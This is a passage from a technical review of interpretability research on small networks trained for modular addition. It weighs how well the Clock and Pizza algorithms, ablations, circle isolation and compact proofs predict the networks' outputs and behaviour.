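The evidence fits best with Clock and Pizza as two ends of a range. Constant attention keeps a network near the Pizza end. Ordinary attention lets it move towards the Clock end, but Model B, the standard example of Clock, does not reach that end. Even if the two kinds of network share much of their machinery, one still needs to know where a particular network lies on the range, because that determines how much its confidence depends on a − b.

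### What the more general description predicts

The approximate Chinese Remainder account covers more networks than either Clock or Pizza. McCracken and colleagues apply it to transformers and to plain networks without attention, with up to four layers, and to moduli that are not prime. It also implies that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of p, which they could test.

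A wrong answer can score nearly as high as the right one only if the two are close on every circle that the network uses. If the frequencies are random, the probability of this falls roughly exponentially as frequencies are added. The number of wrong answers grows only in proportion to p, so a number of frequencies proportional to log p is enough to separate all of them from the right one.

McCracken and colleagues make this precise for m random frequencies with equal weights. They ask when the right answer will beat every other answer by more than δm with probability at least ρ, and their approximate condition is

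m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a margin of about 0.16m with probability one half, this simplifies to m > ln p. That means more than about 4.1 frequencies for p = 59, 4.7 for p = 113 and 8.5 for p = 4,999. The required number of frequencies only about doubles when the modulus becomes 85 times larger.

To test the prediction, researchers trained transformers with moduli from 7 to 4,013 and plain networks with moduli from 3 to 4,999. The moduli included primes, powers of two and other composite numbers. A logarithmic function of the modulus fitted the number of frequencies very well in both kinds of network.

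The test supports the shape of the curve more than any particular number of frequencies. McCracken and colleagues say it is unclear which values of δ and ρ best describe a real network, so the theory does not predict a specific number of frequencies for a given p. They also used different learning rates, batch sizes and weight decay for different moduli, and they found elsewhere that training settings, the number of neurons and the number of layers can all change the number of frequencies.

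The condition also gives only the number of frequencies that are enough, which can differ from the number a network will learn. A network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learns all the available frequencies, which would be 29 at p = 59. Adding a trainable embedding or another hidden layer reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why. To forecast the number of frequencies, one must therefore know both the theorem and how the architecture affects that number.

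The prediction also does not depend on the more general description. The analysed formula is a sum of cosines in a + b − c, which is the Clock logit with equal weights, so someone who had only the Clock algorithm could have derived the same logarithmic growth.

McCracken and colleagues arrived at the general description after an earlier expectation failed. They had expected a network trained on a composite modulus to learn the exact Chinese Remainder Theorem, with frequencies that match the factors. Instead, networks often learned just one such frequency alongside others that matched no factor. They then widened cosets to approximate cosets, which cover both types of frequency. They acknowledge that every neuron that computes a wave satisfies the wider definition. Once we know that a network's neurons compute waves, finding that they respond to approximate cosets therefore gives the account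 no further support.

The more abstract description explains why networks that look different can all add correctly with a few frequencies, and it would still hold if someone discovered a third way to combine two points on a circle. Its main drawback is that it doesn't predict the properties that distinguish Clock from Pizza. The Clock and Pizza formulas do predict these properties, so either can turn out to be wrong about a given network.

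*Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (Li, 2024) shows the same trade-off in one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 113, with most of their weights restricted to −1 and 1, or to −1, 0 and 1. Modular addition has simple step-by-step solutions in whole numbers, and Li thought the restricted weights might lead a network to one that people could read more easily than Clock.

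The binary and ternary networks still relied on a few key frequencies, and their embeddings and logits showed waves like those in ordinary networks. The waves were noisier, especially with binary weights, which made the algorithm harder to read. The binary networks also generalised after far fewer epochs than ordinary ones.

The test could have been more severe, because Li left the embedding and output matrices at full precision after failing to train networks with binary versions of them. These matrices store the circles, so the network never had to represent a smooth wave in its embedding with only two or three values. A forecast that the networks would add with a few waves would have been right, but Li did not establish which algorithm they had learned, so the results cannot confirm or rule out a forecast of Clock or of Pizza.

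## Do the formulas predict outputs on held-out inputs?

The Clock formula gives a score to every possible answer for every pair, so researchers can compare these scores directly with a network's logits. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits of Nanda and colleagues' main network. When the researchers replaced the network's logits with the formula's scores, the loss on held-out pairs fell from 0.00000024 to 0.000000047.

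On average, the network assigned a total probability of about 1 in 4 million to the wrong answers, and the formula assigned them about 1 in 21 million.

### Why the lower loss is not a better prediction

A formula that predicted the logits perfectly would have the same loss as the network. This formula's loss is five times lower, so on average it gives the correct answer a higher probability than the network does.

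The loss measures how well the formula adds, not how closely it matches the network's logits. Doubling all five coefficients would make the loss millions of times lower still, but the formula would then explain none of the variance in those logits, because its errors would be as large as the variation itself.

The Clock formula also gives the right answer the same margin for every pair, whether or not the pair was in the training data. Any differences between pairs in the real network's confidence must therefore lie in the 5% of the variance the formula leaves out, so the formula can't predict which held-out sum the network is most likely to get wrong.

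The remaining 5% seems to interfere with the addition, because leaving it out lowered the loss. Nanda and colleagues found the same pattern in four networks trained from other random starts. Keeping only the key frequencies in the logits reduced the held-out loss from about 0.0000002 to about 0.00000006 in each. The formula seems to capture the part of the network that does the adding, but predicting the network's actual confidence would also require knowing the part it omits.

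### How much does a 95% fit establish?

The formula has only five coefficients to adjust, so the close fit is unlikely to be luck, but a wrong formula can also fit well. Because the Clock and Pizza logits differ only by Pizza's extra factor, Clock's cosines would explain 8/π², or about 81%, of the variance in the logits of a perfect Pizza network. The 95% is therefore weaker evidence for Clock over Pizza than it would be if the wrong formula explained almost none of the variance.

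Yip and colleagues found this problem in a network with constant attention and p = 59. The Pizza formula explained 86% of the variance in its logits, while the Clock formula explained 98%. But when they isolated the part of the output that comes from taking absolute values, Pizza explained 99% of it and Clock 85%. The network's main waves carried out Pizza, but the smaller waves at twice each key frequency made the total look like Clock. Clock therefore predicted this network's outputs better, even though Pizza better described how the network produced them.

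Variance explained is also an average over all the logits, whereas a network's answer depends only on which logit is highest. Suppose a network's logits are exactly the sum of the five cosines in the earlier table, with equal weights. The right answer scores 5, and the answer 16 above it scores 2.59. If we lower the first score by 1.21 and raise the second by 1.21 for every input pair, the network gets every sum wrong, but the formula still explains about 99% of the variance in its logits. Replacing the network's logits with the formula's scores would then raise its accuracy from 0% to 100%.

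The real network is nothing like this, as its low loss on the held-out pairs confirms. But we know this from running the network, and could not have learned it from the 95% fit or the formula's own low loss.

### A stricter test

Nanda and colleagues fitted and scored the formula on the same full table of input pairs. A stricter test would fit the coefficients on the 3,830 or so training pairs, fix them, and compare the formula's scores with the network's logits on the other 8,900. Reading the frequencies from the weights would be fair, because the held-out pairs played no part in training those weights. The formula would probably pass this test on a fully trained network, since five coefficients fitted to over 400,000 logits leave little room for overfitting. The test would be harder to pass midway through training, when a network has memorised the training pairs but cannot yet add the others.

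Swaroop (2026) came close to running this test in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*. Swaroop trained networks with a single layer of 256 neurons to add modulo 97, using 30% of the input pairs. In some runs, Swaroop deliberately made a share of the training answers wrong. A network can memorise these answers, but they make it harder to learn to add.

Swaroop then made an idealised copy of each network by replacing each neuron's weights with perfect waves. These had the same frequency and offsets as the strongest wave in the original weights. The incoming weights became square waves, which jump between two values, because the trained weights had nearly that shape. The outgoing weights became cosines. The held-out pairs did not influence the copy, so its answers on them were predictions made from the trained weights.

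| Network | Network's accuracy on held-out pairs | Copy's accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct training answers, end of training | 99.98% | 99.92% |
| Correct training answers, when the network first fitted the training pairs | 0.00% | 85.2% |
| 30% wrong training answers, end of training | 0.40% | 95.8% |
| Correct training answers, tanh in place of ReLU | 99.6% | 0.8% |

The copy matches the network's accuracy only in the first row. In the third, the network is right on 0.40% of the held-out pairs and the copy on 95.8%, so the two can give the same answer on at most about 4.6% of them. The networks in the last row used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of a rectifier. They added almost perfectly, but their copies did no better than chance. The networks' offsets followed a slightly different rule, which Swaroop left for later work.

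Swaroop scored the copies against the right answers, not the networks' outputs, to find out whether the weights already contained a method of adding. There is good evidence that they did, because the same procedure applied to random weights gave only chance accuracy, about 1 in 97. But to predict that a network will give correct answers, it is not enough to find a correct algorithm in its weights. We also have to know whether the algorithm outweighs everything else the network computes.

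### Simplified models and unfamiliar inputs

Errors in both directions also occur outside arithmetic. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to predict which bracket should close next in strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. They then simplified one attention layer by keeping only the few dimensions along which its internal vectors varied most.

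With just four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified network often made different predictions. Another simplified version, in which the layer attended to one position at a time, matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

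The researchers found a similar gap in transformers trained to complete Java code. Simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest where a network had to use one earlier detail precisely, such as when repeating a name already used in the code. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on such names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. Deeper nesting within Java caused no clear gap, so unfamiliar inputs do not always reduce agreement.

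Friedman and colleagues suggest that these methods keep the features that vary most in the data used to simplify the network, and that a network may rely on weaker features only when an input is unusual. The same could be true of five cosines chosen because they account for most of the variance. We have little opportunity to test this with modular addition, because the held-out pairs are a random sample from the same table as the training pairs, and no inputs exist outside that table. If a formula succeeds on them, we learn little about how a similar simplification of a language model would do on a new kind of text.

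### Compact proofs

The comparisons so far are averages, and an average can hide the errors that matter. A compact proof instead gives a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy over all inputs, including those that nobody has run. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed the method on networks that pick the largest of four numbers. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, used a version with four steps:

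1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. For each input, find the idealised network's margin, which is how far the right answer's logit exceeds the next highest.
3. For each input, find a limit on how much of that margin the real network could lose. This is the most that the right answer's logit could fall plus the most that a wrong answer's could rise.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the limit. The real network must be right on all of these, so their share is the guaranteed accuracy.

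The proof is compact if these steps take less work than running every input. A good explanation saves work because it lets us skip calculations that would only repeat others. In the Clock formula, for example, the margin is the same for every pair, so one calculation completes the second step for all 12,769 pairs.

In the idealised network with five equal cosines, the right answer scores 5 and every wrong answer at most 2.59, a margin of 2.41. Suppose we can prove from the weights that every logit in the real network is within 0.8 of its idealised value for 10,000 of the pairs, and within 1.5 for the other 2,769. For the 10,000 pairs, the right answer scores at least 4.2 and every wrong answer at most 3.39, so the network must be right. For the other 2,769, the right answer could score as low as 3.5 and a wrong one as high as 4.09, so those pairs don't count towards the guarantee. The guaranteed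 accuracy is therefore 10,000/12,769, or about 78%, although the network may get every pair right.

A compact proof is the strongest form of held-out prediction because its guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong. A wrong explanation makes the idealised network a poor match for the real one, which lowers the guarantee. For the network that was always wrong by 16, the formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits. But the network's logits differ from the formula's by enough to eliminate the whole margin on every pair, so a compact proof would guarantee 0% accuracy.

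*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for grading mechanistic explanations because a proof's guarantee reflects the explanation's accuracy and its length reflects the explanation's simplicity. In practice, shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. For the largest-of-four task, Gross and colleagues ran all 16.8 million inputs, which took about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gave the exact accuracy, an average of 99.92% over 151 networks. A proof that used part of their explanation needed about 34 million operations and guaranteed 95.3%. Proofs that used more of the explanation needed only about 2 million, but the guarantee fell to 70% or less.

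### Why a loose bound is weak evidence against an explanation

Much of that loss comes from having to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose each logit's deviation from the idealised network is the sum of 100 small errors, each 0.02 in size. If their signs vary at random, they mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.2, far too small to change an answer when the margin is 2.41. A proof that uses only the size of the errors must allow for all 100 having the harmful sign, for a total of 2. The right answer's logit could then fall to 3 and a wrong one's could rise to 4.59, so the guaranteed accuracy is 0%, even though the explanation describes the network well.

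Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified several of a network's matrices separately. Each simplification introduced only a small error, but the worst-case total was orders of magnitude larger than the actual total error, so the guarantee was useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

A low guarantee can therefore mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the proof gave too loose a bound. For example, Yip and colleagues measured errors of 3% to 5% in their account of how Pizza networks double angles, but could only prove upper bounds of 48% to 70%. A high guarantee isn't ambiguous in this way, so Wu and colleagues treat a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation and a loose one as only weak evidence against it.

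Low guarantees are more informative when researchers compare many networks using the same proof method. Gross and colleagues found that proofs of the same type tended to give higher guarantees for networks that fitted the simplified description more closely. Wu and colleagues, working on permutation groups, examined the networks for which their proof had failed and found that many did not match the explanation.

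## Do the formulas predict what happens when a network is altered?

The Clock and Pizza formulas specify which quantities a network's answer depends on, so they imply which parts the network could lose and still add correctly. Researchers have tested these predictions by ablation, which means removing or replacing one component of a network to see what changes.

### Removing frequencies from a Clock network

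Nanda and colleagues wrote their main network's logits as a sum of waves in a and b. They then removed the waves of each of the 56 frequencies, one at a time, and measured the loss. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm.

The Clock formula predicts both results and the rough size of the damage. With five equal cosines, the right answer scores 2.41 higher than the runner-up. Removing one cosine cuts this margin to between 0.76 (without frequency 52) and 1.46 (without frequency 14), but the right answer still scores highest. If we scale the five cosines so that their loss matches the real network's 0.00000024, the loss after one removal should be between about 0.0002 and 0.01. This is hundreds to tens of thousands of times higher, but the network should still get every sum right. Nanda and colleagues did not compare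 the size of the rise with the formula, so their ablations test only the predicted direction of the change.

Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, ablated frequencies in a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one after another. This network also used the Clock method. It was robust to losing any single frequency, but its performance fell drastically as Rangamani removed more. The formula is consistent with both this robustness and the sharp rises in loss in the transformer, because a loss that starts near zero can rise ten-thousandfold before the network makes a mistake.

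If all the key frequencies are missing, the Clock formula gives every answer the same score, so the loss should be 4.73, the value for uniform guessing. When Nanda and colleagues removed the key frequencies from four networks trained from other random starts, the loss rose to between 6.5 and about 11. The algorithm therefore predicted that the networks would fail, but not that they would do worse than guessing. The remaining logits were still higher for some answers than for others. Even if these differences were unrelated to the right answer, they would push the loss above 4.73, because the loss penalises confident mistakes more than uncertainty. The same reasoning explains why the loss was 5.27 after the ten output directions were removed.

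### Making the network more like the formula

Nanda and colleagues also replaced parts of the main network with the formulas they should compute according to the algorithm. If the algorithm is right, these replacements should make little difference.

| Change to the main network | Loss on held-out pairs |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted polynomials | Up 3% |
| Replace the curve that sets the attention weights with a straight line | Down 12% |
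| Keep only the ten predicted output directions | Down 50% |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | Down 70% |
| Keep only the key-frequency waves in a + b in the neurons | Down 77% |

The polynomials in the first row contain sines and cosines of a and b at a single frequency, and products of two of them, as Clock requires. The researchers fitted a polynomial to each neuron and replaced the neuron with it wherever it explained more than 85% of the neuron's variance. The 3% rise is small, considering that the replacement discarded up to 15% of the variance in each of these neurons.

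The other four changes lowered the loss, which the algorithm did not predict. These changes removed material that the algorithm has no term for, so the algorithm implies only that the network can add without that material.

These improvements are not independent evidence either. Apart from a small contribution that bypasses the neurons, the logits are a weighted sum of the neurons' values, so filtering a wave out of every neuron also filters it out of the logits. The last two rows of the table therefore describe nearly the same operation, and replacing the logits with five fitted cosines is nearly the same as well. The losses after these three changes were 0.000000072, 0.000000055 and 0.000000047, falling as the filter became stricter.

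### A part that the algorithm has no use for

Nanda and colleagues also removed larger parts of the network. Setting the output of the attention heads to zero raised the loss to 24.3. Anyone who knows the architecture would expect a failure, because only attention can bring a and b to the position where the network gives its answer.

A skip connection also runs around the attention heads. At the equals sign, it carries that sign's embedding, which is the same for every pair (a, b). Clock does not use this embedding, yet setting the skip connection to zero raised the loss to 19.1, far worse than guessing. Setting the skip connection around the neurons to zero raised the loss only to 0.0000009 and did not change accuracy.

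The likely reason is that a rectifier responds to its total input. The constant vector shifts the point at which each neuron switches on, and training adjusted the other weights to fit that shift. Replacing the vector with its average over all pairs would have changed nothing, because the vector is the same for every pair. The result of an ablation can therefore depend on what replaces the removed part, and the algorithm alone does not determine what the replacement should be.

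### Keeping one circle

Zhong and colleagues altered the embedding instead. In a procedure they call circle isolation, they kept only two of its principal components, which form a circle, and ran the rest of the trained network unchanged. They did this to both Model A (their Pizza network) and Model B (their Clock network).

With a single circle, a Pizza network should fail when a − b puts the two numbers nearly opposite each other, while a Clock network's accuracy should not depend on a − b. Both predictions held. With one circle, Model A's accuracy was 32.8% overall and fell to zero at particular values of a − b, while Model B's accuracy did not vary with a − b.

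The logits agreed with the formulas too. For each of Model A's three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the isolated logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. The 75% doesn't suggest that Model A was partly using Clock, because the Clock formula would explain roughly 80% of the variance even for a perfect Pizza circle.

The Pizza formula predicts which differences cause errors, but not the figure of 32.8%. The number of pairs that fail depends on the network's weights, specifically on how large the network's imperfections are compared with the tiny margins of a single circle.

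According to the Clock formula, the right answer should have the same logit for every pair, but in Model B this logit unexpectedly varied with a + b after isolation. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the network adds the angles almost perfectly and that the error arises when it converts the result into scores for the answers. That is plausible because a + b determines the right answer, so any fixed bonus or penalty for each answer c would produce this pattern. Neurons that had served the missing circles might supply such bonuses, since they can still have a constant output without their usual input.

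Zhong and colleagues report two different accuracies for Model A with its three main circles. Keeping only the first six principal components, which form these circles, gave 91.4%. A footnote says the three circles can achieve 99.7%, which is also the accuracy reported after removing three smaller circles with twice the frequencies of the main ones. With all six circles, accuracy was 100%.

The researchers do not explain why the two figures differ. Most likely, 99.7% is the accuracy after deleting only the three smaller circles from the embedding, while 91.4% is the accuracy after deleting everything beyond the first six components. Of the 3,481 pairs, the network gets about 10 wrong in the first case and about 300 wrong in the second. If the three main circles alone reach only 91.4%, the smaller ones correct hundreds of sums, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' view that they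 play no significant role in the final predictions.

Zhong and colleagues also isolated circles in a network with separate embeddings for its two inputs. The circles for a and b were slightly misaligned, so the points for a = 6 and b = 3 nearly coincided on one of them. Under the Pizza algorithm, confidence should be highest where the points coincide, which is not necessarily where a = b. The right answer's logit was close to its maximum for this pair, and the whole pattern had shifted to match. The researchers found this explanation after seeing the pattern, but it required no change to the algorithm.

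### How severe were these tests?

A test is severe if a wrong explanation would probably fail it. The frequency ablations, like the removal of the ten output directions, are not severe in this sense. The key frequencies are the largest components in the weights, so almost any account of the network would predict that removing them does the most damage. Testing all 56 frequencies rules out a lucky choice, but it doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that removing larger components does more damage.

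A Pizza network would probably have passed the same tests. It also relies on a few frequencies, so only removing those would ruin its performance. The filter that keeps only waves in a + b wouldn't hurt it either. The Pizza factor averages about 0.64 over all values of a − b, so the filter would turn each Pizza logit into about 0.64 times the Clock logit, and the correct answer would still have the highest logit. The filter might even lower the loss, because it would give weak pairs the same margin as strong ones. These ablations therefore support the claim that the network adds with a few waves, but they can't establish that it combines them by Clock.

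Circle isolation is a more severe test, because Clock and Pizza predict different results and neither result follows from the size of the components. Zhong and colleagues already had the explanation when they designed the test, and they had seen that the intact Model A's logits depended on a − b. But the intact network made no errors, so they could not have inferred from its behaviour alone that accuracy would fall to zero at particular differences.

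### Changes not designed around the algorithm

Other researchers have altered these networks without targeting particular frequencies or circles. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, the researchers trained an attention-free network to add modulo 23, then replaced its rectifiers with other functions without changing the weights. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, x², x⁴, x⁸ and the exponential function, but fell to about 4%, the rate expected from random guessing among 23 answers, with x and x³.

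This robustness follows from the Pizza algorithm, although the researchers called it surprising. The network adds its two inputs before the neurons, so it has to double the angle of the midpoint, which requires treating opposite directions alike. An even function such as x² does this because it gives the same output for u and −u. An odd function such as x³ reverses the sign, so the contributions from opposite directions cancel. A rectifier works because it equals half of x plus half of |x|, and across neurons with evenly spread offsets, the x parts cancel and the |x| parts remain. The exponential function also has an even part.

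Someone who understood this step could have predicted which replacements would work, but the researchers explained the results only after seeing them. The results are still good evidence for the algorithm, because nobody devised it to explain how a network would behave with x⁸ in place of its rectifiers.

The formulas are less helpful for predicting the effects of random noise. McCracken and colleagues took one network trained to add modulo 91 and grouped its neurons by frequency. They multiplied each weight attached to a group by its own random factor, and the loss remained stable up to a noise level where a typical factor was between about 0.8 and 1.25. In the algorithm, many neurons contribute to each wave and their errors partly cancel, which may explain why the network tolerates some noise. But the algorithm does not specify the noise level at which the network would start to fail, because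 that depends on the number of neurons in each group, the size of their weights and the margins between answers.

McCracken and colleagues also deleted neurons at random from each group. Two groups had only four neurons each, and deleting all four had little effect on accuracy. In their general account, each frequency helps narrow down the answer, but the account does not give the importance of each group, which has to be measured in the particular network.

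Pruning, which permanently removes some of a network's weights, has provided weaker evidence. *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (2023) compared the weights kept by pruning a network that had already generalised with those kept by four methods that prune before training. Only the weights kept from the generalised network followed the same periodic pattern as that network's weights. This result fits the Fourier account, but it is not a demanding test. If a row of weights forms a wave and pruning removes the smallest ones, the gaps will fall where the wave crosses zero, however the network uses the wave.

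Nanda and colleagues trained networks with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. The dropout networks that generalised used five to nine key frequencies, compared with two to five in those trained with weight decay, and their embeddings were less concentrated on a few frequencies. The researchers suggest that dropout creates a need for redundancy, but note that these networks may not have trained for long enough. Extra frequencies would widen the margin, but the Clock formula does not predict how many a network will add.

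Adversarial tests, which look for the smallest change that causes an error, seem to be rare or missing for these networks. The inputs are whole numbers, so a tester would have to make small changes to the embedding vectors instead, and the two formulas predict different results for such changes. If the tester moved the point for a directly opposite b on one circle of a Pizza network, the midpoint would land at the centre and that circle would stop contributing to the answer. In a Clock network, the circle would contribute as strongly as before, but in favour of a different sum.

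## What does the algorithm leave out about the weights?

The Pizza algorithm requires the neurons to double an angle, but it doesn't specify how a few hundred ReLU neurons should do this. Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by running every input through their networks. They also printed all 176 weights and biases for the 44 neurons that served one circle, but did not find a rule connecting the numbers. Yip and colleagues found one and, while checking it, found a second mechanism that the Pizza formula omits.

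### Each neuron as a rectangle

The main network, which had constant attention and 512 neurons, added modulo 59 using frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. Nearly every neuron used just one of these. For most neurons, a single frequency accounted for more than 96% of the variance in the neuron's input and more than 98% of the variance in its outgoing weights.

Each neuron also has an offset φ, which sets where its wave peaks. Write s for w_k(a + b)/2, which is half the summed angle. The neuron's output is then ReLU[cos(s + φ)], multiplied by the Pizza factor |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)|, which is the same for every neuron of that frequency. The outgoing weights form a wave across the possible answers c, with an offset of their own. Yip and colleagues found that this output offset was almost exactly twice the input offset. Leaving out the Pizza factor, the neuron therefore adds to the score of c in proportion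 to

ReLU[cos(s + φ)] × cos(w_k c + 2φ)

Suppose we plot this quantity as a curve, with φ running once around the circle from −π to π. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle. Its offset sets the rectangle's position and height, and the size of its weights sets the width. Summing the neurons means summing the rectangles, which is a standard way to approximate the area under a curve. The exact area is

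∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] cos(w_k c + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w_k(a + b − c))

Multiplying this by the Pizza factor gives the Pizza logit, up to a constant.

To evaluate the integral, let θ = s + φ and D = w_k(a + b − c). The second cosine becomes cos(2θ − D), which equals cos 2θ cos D + sin 2θ sin D. The sine term integrates to zero, because ReLU(cos θ) is the same for θ and −θ while sin 2θ changes sign. ReLU(cos θ) is zero unless θ lies between −π/2 and π/2, so the area is cos D times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ over that range. Since cos θ cos 2θ = ½(cos θ + cos 3θ), that integral is ½(2 − 2/3) = 2/3, and the area is (2/3) cos D.

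For example, take s = 0 and the right answer, c = 0. A neuron with offset 0 has height 1, one at 45 degrees has height 0, and one at 60 degrees has height −0.25. Neurons more than 90 degrees away are switched off. The positive heights outweigh the negative ones, and the total is 2/3. For an answer on the opposite side of the circle, every height changes sign and the total is −2/3.

Because the offset is doubled, it also doesn't matter which side of the centre the midpoint of a and b is on. Moving the midpoint to the other side is equivalent to shifting φ by half a turn, which shifts 2φ by a full turn and leaves the area unchanged.

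Yip's team tested the integral only in networks with constant attention, but a similar method could work in other architectures, since the first-layer neurons that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied had much the same form with or without ordinary attention. If a neuron has separate offsets for a and b, as in the network that *Probability-Signature Dynamics* constructs, its output offset is their sum, which is 2φ when both equal φ.

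### Where the doubled offset comes from

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* reports the same doubled offset in a network without attention, trained modulo 23, and explains how training produces it. If a neuron's output offset is not twice its input offset, the gradient shifts the two offsets in opposite directions until it is. The neuron's weights grow fastest when the offsets have this 2:1 ratio, and larger weights make the offsets approach it faster.

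The proof covers neurons that square their input instead of applying a ReLU. It assumes small initial weights, training on every pair, and neurons that start with a single frequency. Under those assumptions, one can predict before training that each neuron's output offset will be double its input offset. The input offsets depend on the random starting weights, so they can't be predicted from the algorithm. The paper proves that they spread evenly around the circle in the limit of infinitely many neurons, but a real network has only a limited number of neurons at each frequency.

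### Why a Pizza network can look like Clock

In the main network, the Clock formula fitted the full logits better than the Pizza formula (98% of the variance against 86%), but Pizza fitted the absolute-value part better (99% against 85%). The 86% and 85% fits are barely better than a wrong formula would achieve. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that each formula explains 81% of the variance in artificial logits made from the other.

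The reversal comes from small waves at twice each main frequency. To see what they do, write d for w_k(a − b), the angle between a and b on the main circle. On a circle with twice the frequency, the two numbers are at angles 2w_k a and 2w_k b, and their midpoint is

cos d × [cos(w_k(a + b)), sin(w_k(a + b))]

This midpoint is already at the full summed angle, so the network doesn't have to double anything. It can score each answer directly from these coordinates. With a minus sign, the score is

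−cos d × cos(w_k(a + b − c))

When a and b are opposite each other on the main circle, the Pizza factor is zero, but −cos d is 1. The extra term therefore supports the right answer most strongly where Pizza is weakest. When a = b, the extra term counts against the right answer, but the Pizza score is at its maximum.

The same neurons produce both terms. A typical neuron has a main wave and a smaller wave at twice the frequency, whose offset is twice the main wave's offset plus half a turn. The half turn supplies the minus sign. The absolute-value part of the rectifier carries out Pizza's doubling. The other part copies the input, and there the main waves cancel across the neurons, but the smaller waves match the output offsets and add up.

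The Pizza factor |cos(d/2)| is approximately 0.64 + 0.42 cos d, plus smaller waves. If the network subtracts 0.42 cos d, the factor becomes nearly constant, so the total resembles the Clock formula, where the factor is constant. The table shows the factor multiplying cos(w_k(a + b − c)) if the network subtracts slightly less, 0.37 cos d.

| Angle between a and b on the main circle | Pizza factor | Extra term | Total |
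|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (a = b) | 1.00 | −0.37 | 0.63 |
| 60° | 0.87 | −0.19 | 0.68 |
| 120° | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 180° | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

With these totals, Clock would explain about 98.5% of the variance and Pizza about 86%, close to the figures Yip and colleagues measured. One adjustable number therefore accounts for both figures. This is a fit after the fact, but it supports the view that the network uses Pizza with a correction.

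With the correction in the table, a Pizza network's confidence on a single circle should peak when a and b are roughly a quarter of a turn apart, rather than when a = b as first predicted.

The correction also lowers the scores of two wrong answers, 2a and 2b, because the extra term equals −½[cos(w_k(2a − c)) + cos(w_k(2b − c))]. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* shows that in an idealised network with squaring neurons, all frequencies at equal strength and balanced offsets, the Pizza factor creates false peaks at these two answers, each half as high as the peak at a + b. A correction of the right size would remove them.

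Fitting the Clock and Pizza formulas to the logits together would not have revealed the Pizza mechanism in Yip's network. *Grokking Can Be Steered* uses such a test on networks trained with several learning rules. Adding Pizza terms to the Clock fit raised the variance explained by at most 0.12 percentage points, compared with 19 points for artificial Pizza logits, which is good evidence that those networks' outputs are not Pizza-like. But in Yip's network, Clock already explained 98% of the variance, so the gain could not have exceeded 2 points. The test would have classed the outputs as nearly Clock, even though the network computes them with the Pizza mechanism.

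Distance irrelevance might have led to a different conclusion. It measures whether a − b accounts for the variation in the right answer's logit, regardless of how large that variation is. In the corrected formula, that logit still depends only on a − b, so distance irrelevance is zero, as it is for pure Pizza.

### Do the smaller circles matter?

Zhong and colleagues had already found these extra waves, which they called accompanying pizzas, and derived the same term, −cos d cos(w_k(a + b − c)). When they kept only one accompanying circle in Model A's embedding, the term explained 97.2% to 97.7% of the variance in the logits. Yet they concluded that the accompanying circles do not play a significant role in the network's final predictions.

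Their evidence was that accuracy stayed at 99.7% without the accompanying circles but was only 16.7% with those circles alone. Yip and colleagues looked at the logits instead, which a term can change a lot without changing which answer scores highest. They also say that their network would work with only the absolute-value part. So the two groups agree that the correction is mostly unnecessary for getting the right answer. It does affect confidence, and therefore the loss, because the loss depends heavily on the pairs with the smallest margins.

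The different methods also help explain why Pizza fitted one group's logits much better. Zhong's team got their 99% fits after isolating a single main circle, which removes the accompanying circle and the correction with it. The 86% fit comes from an intact network.

Training may also have made the networks different. Zhong's team suggested that accompanying circles form early to cover Pizza's weak pairs, and that weight decay later shrinks them. In a constant-attention network after 600 epochs, removing one such circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%, a larger drop than removing all three caused in the fully trained Model A. Zhong's team trained for 20,000 epochs with weight decay set to 2, while Yip's team trained for 10,000 epochs with it set to 0.01. If the suggestion is right, the correction should be stronger in the networks Yip's team trained. Training networks that differ only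 in weight decay would test this.

### What the weights guarantee

The integral also allows a guarantee, in the style of a compact proof, that can be computed from the weights without running every input. Running the layer of neurons on all 3,481 pairs takes more than 200 million operations, whereas the work needed to bound the integration error grows only linearly with the number of neurons.

To bound the total error, Yip and colleagues placed the rectangles side by side in order of their offsets. Each rectangle approximates the stretch of curve above it, but its height is exact only at its own neuron's offset. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so the error at any point is at most twice the distance from that offset. Adding up these worst cases gives a bound that does not depend on a, b or c, so a single calculation covers all 205,379 combinations. The researchers then added an allowance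 for output offsets that are not exactly double the input offsets.

| Frequency | Actual error | Guaranteed maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

The percentages are relative to the average size of the integral, so a guarantee of 100% or more would be useless. The guarantees here are all below 100%, but they are 10 to 18 times the actual errors.

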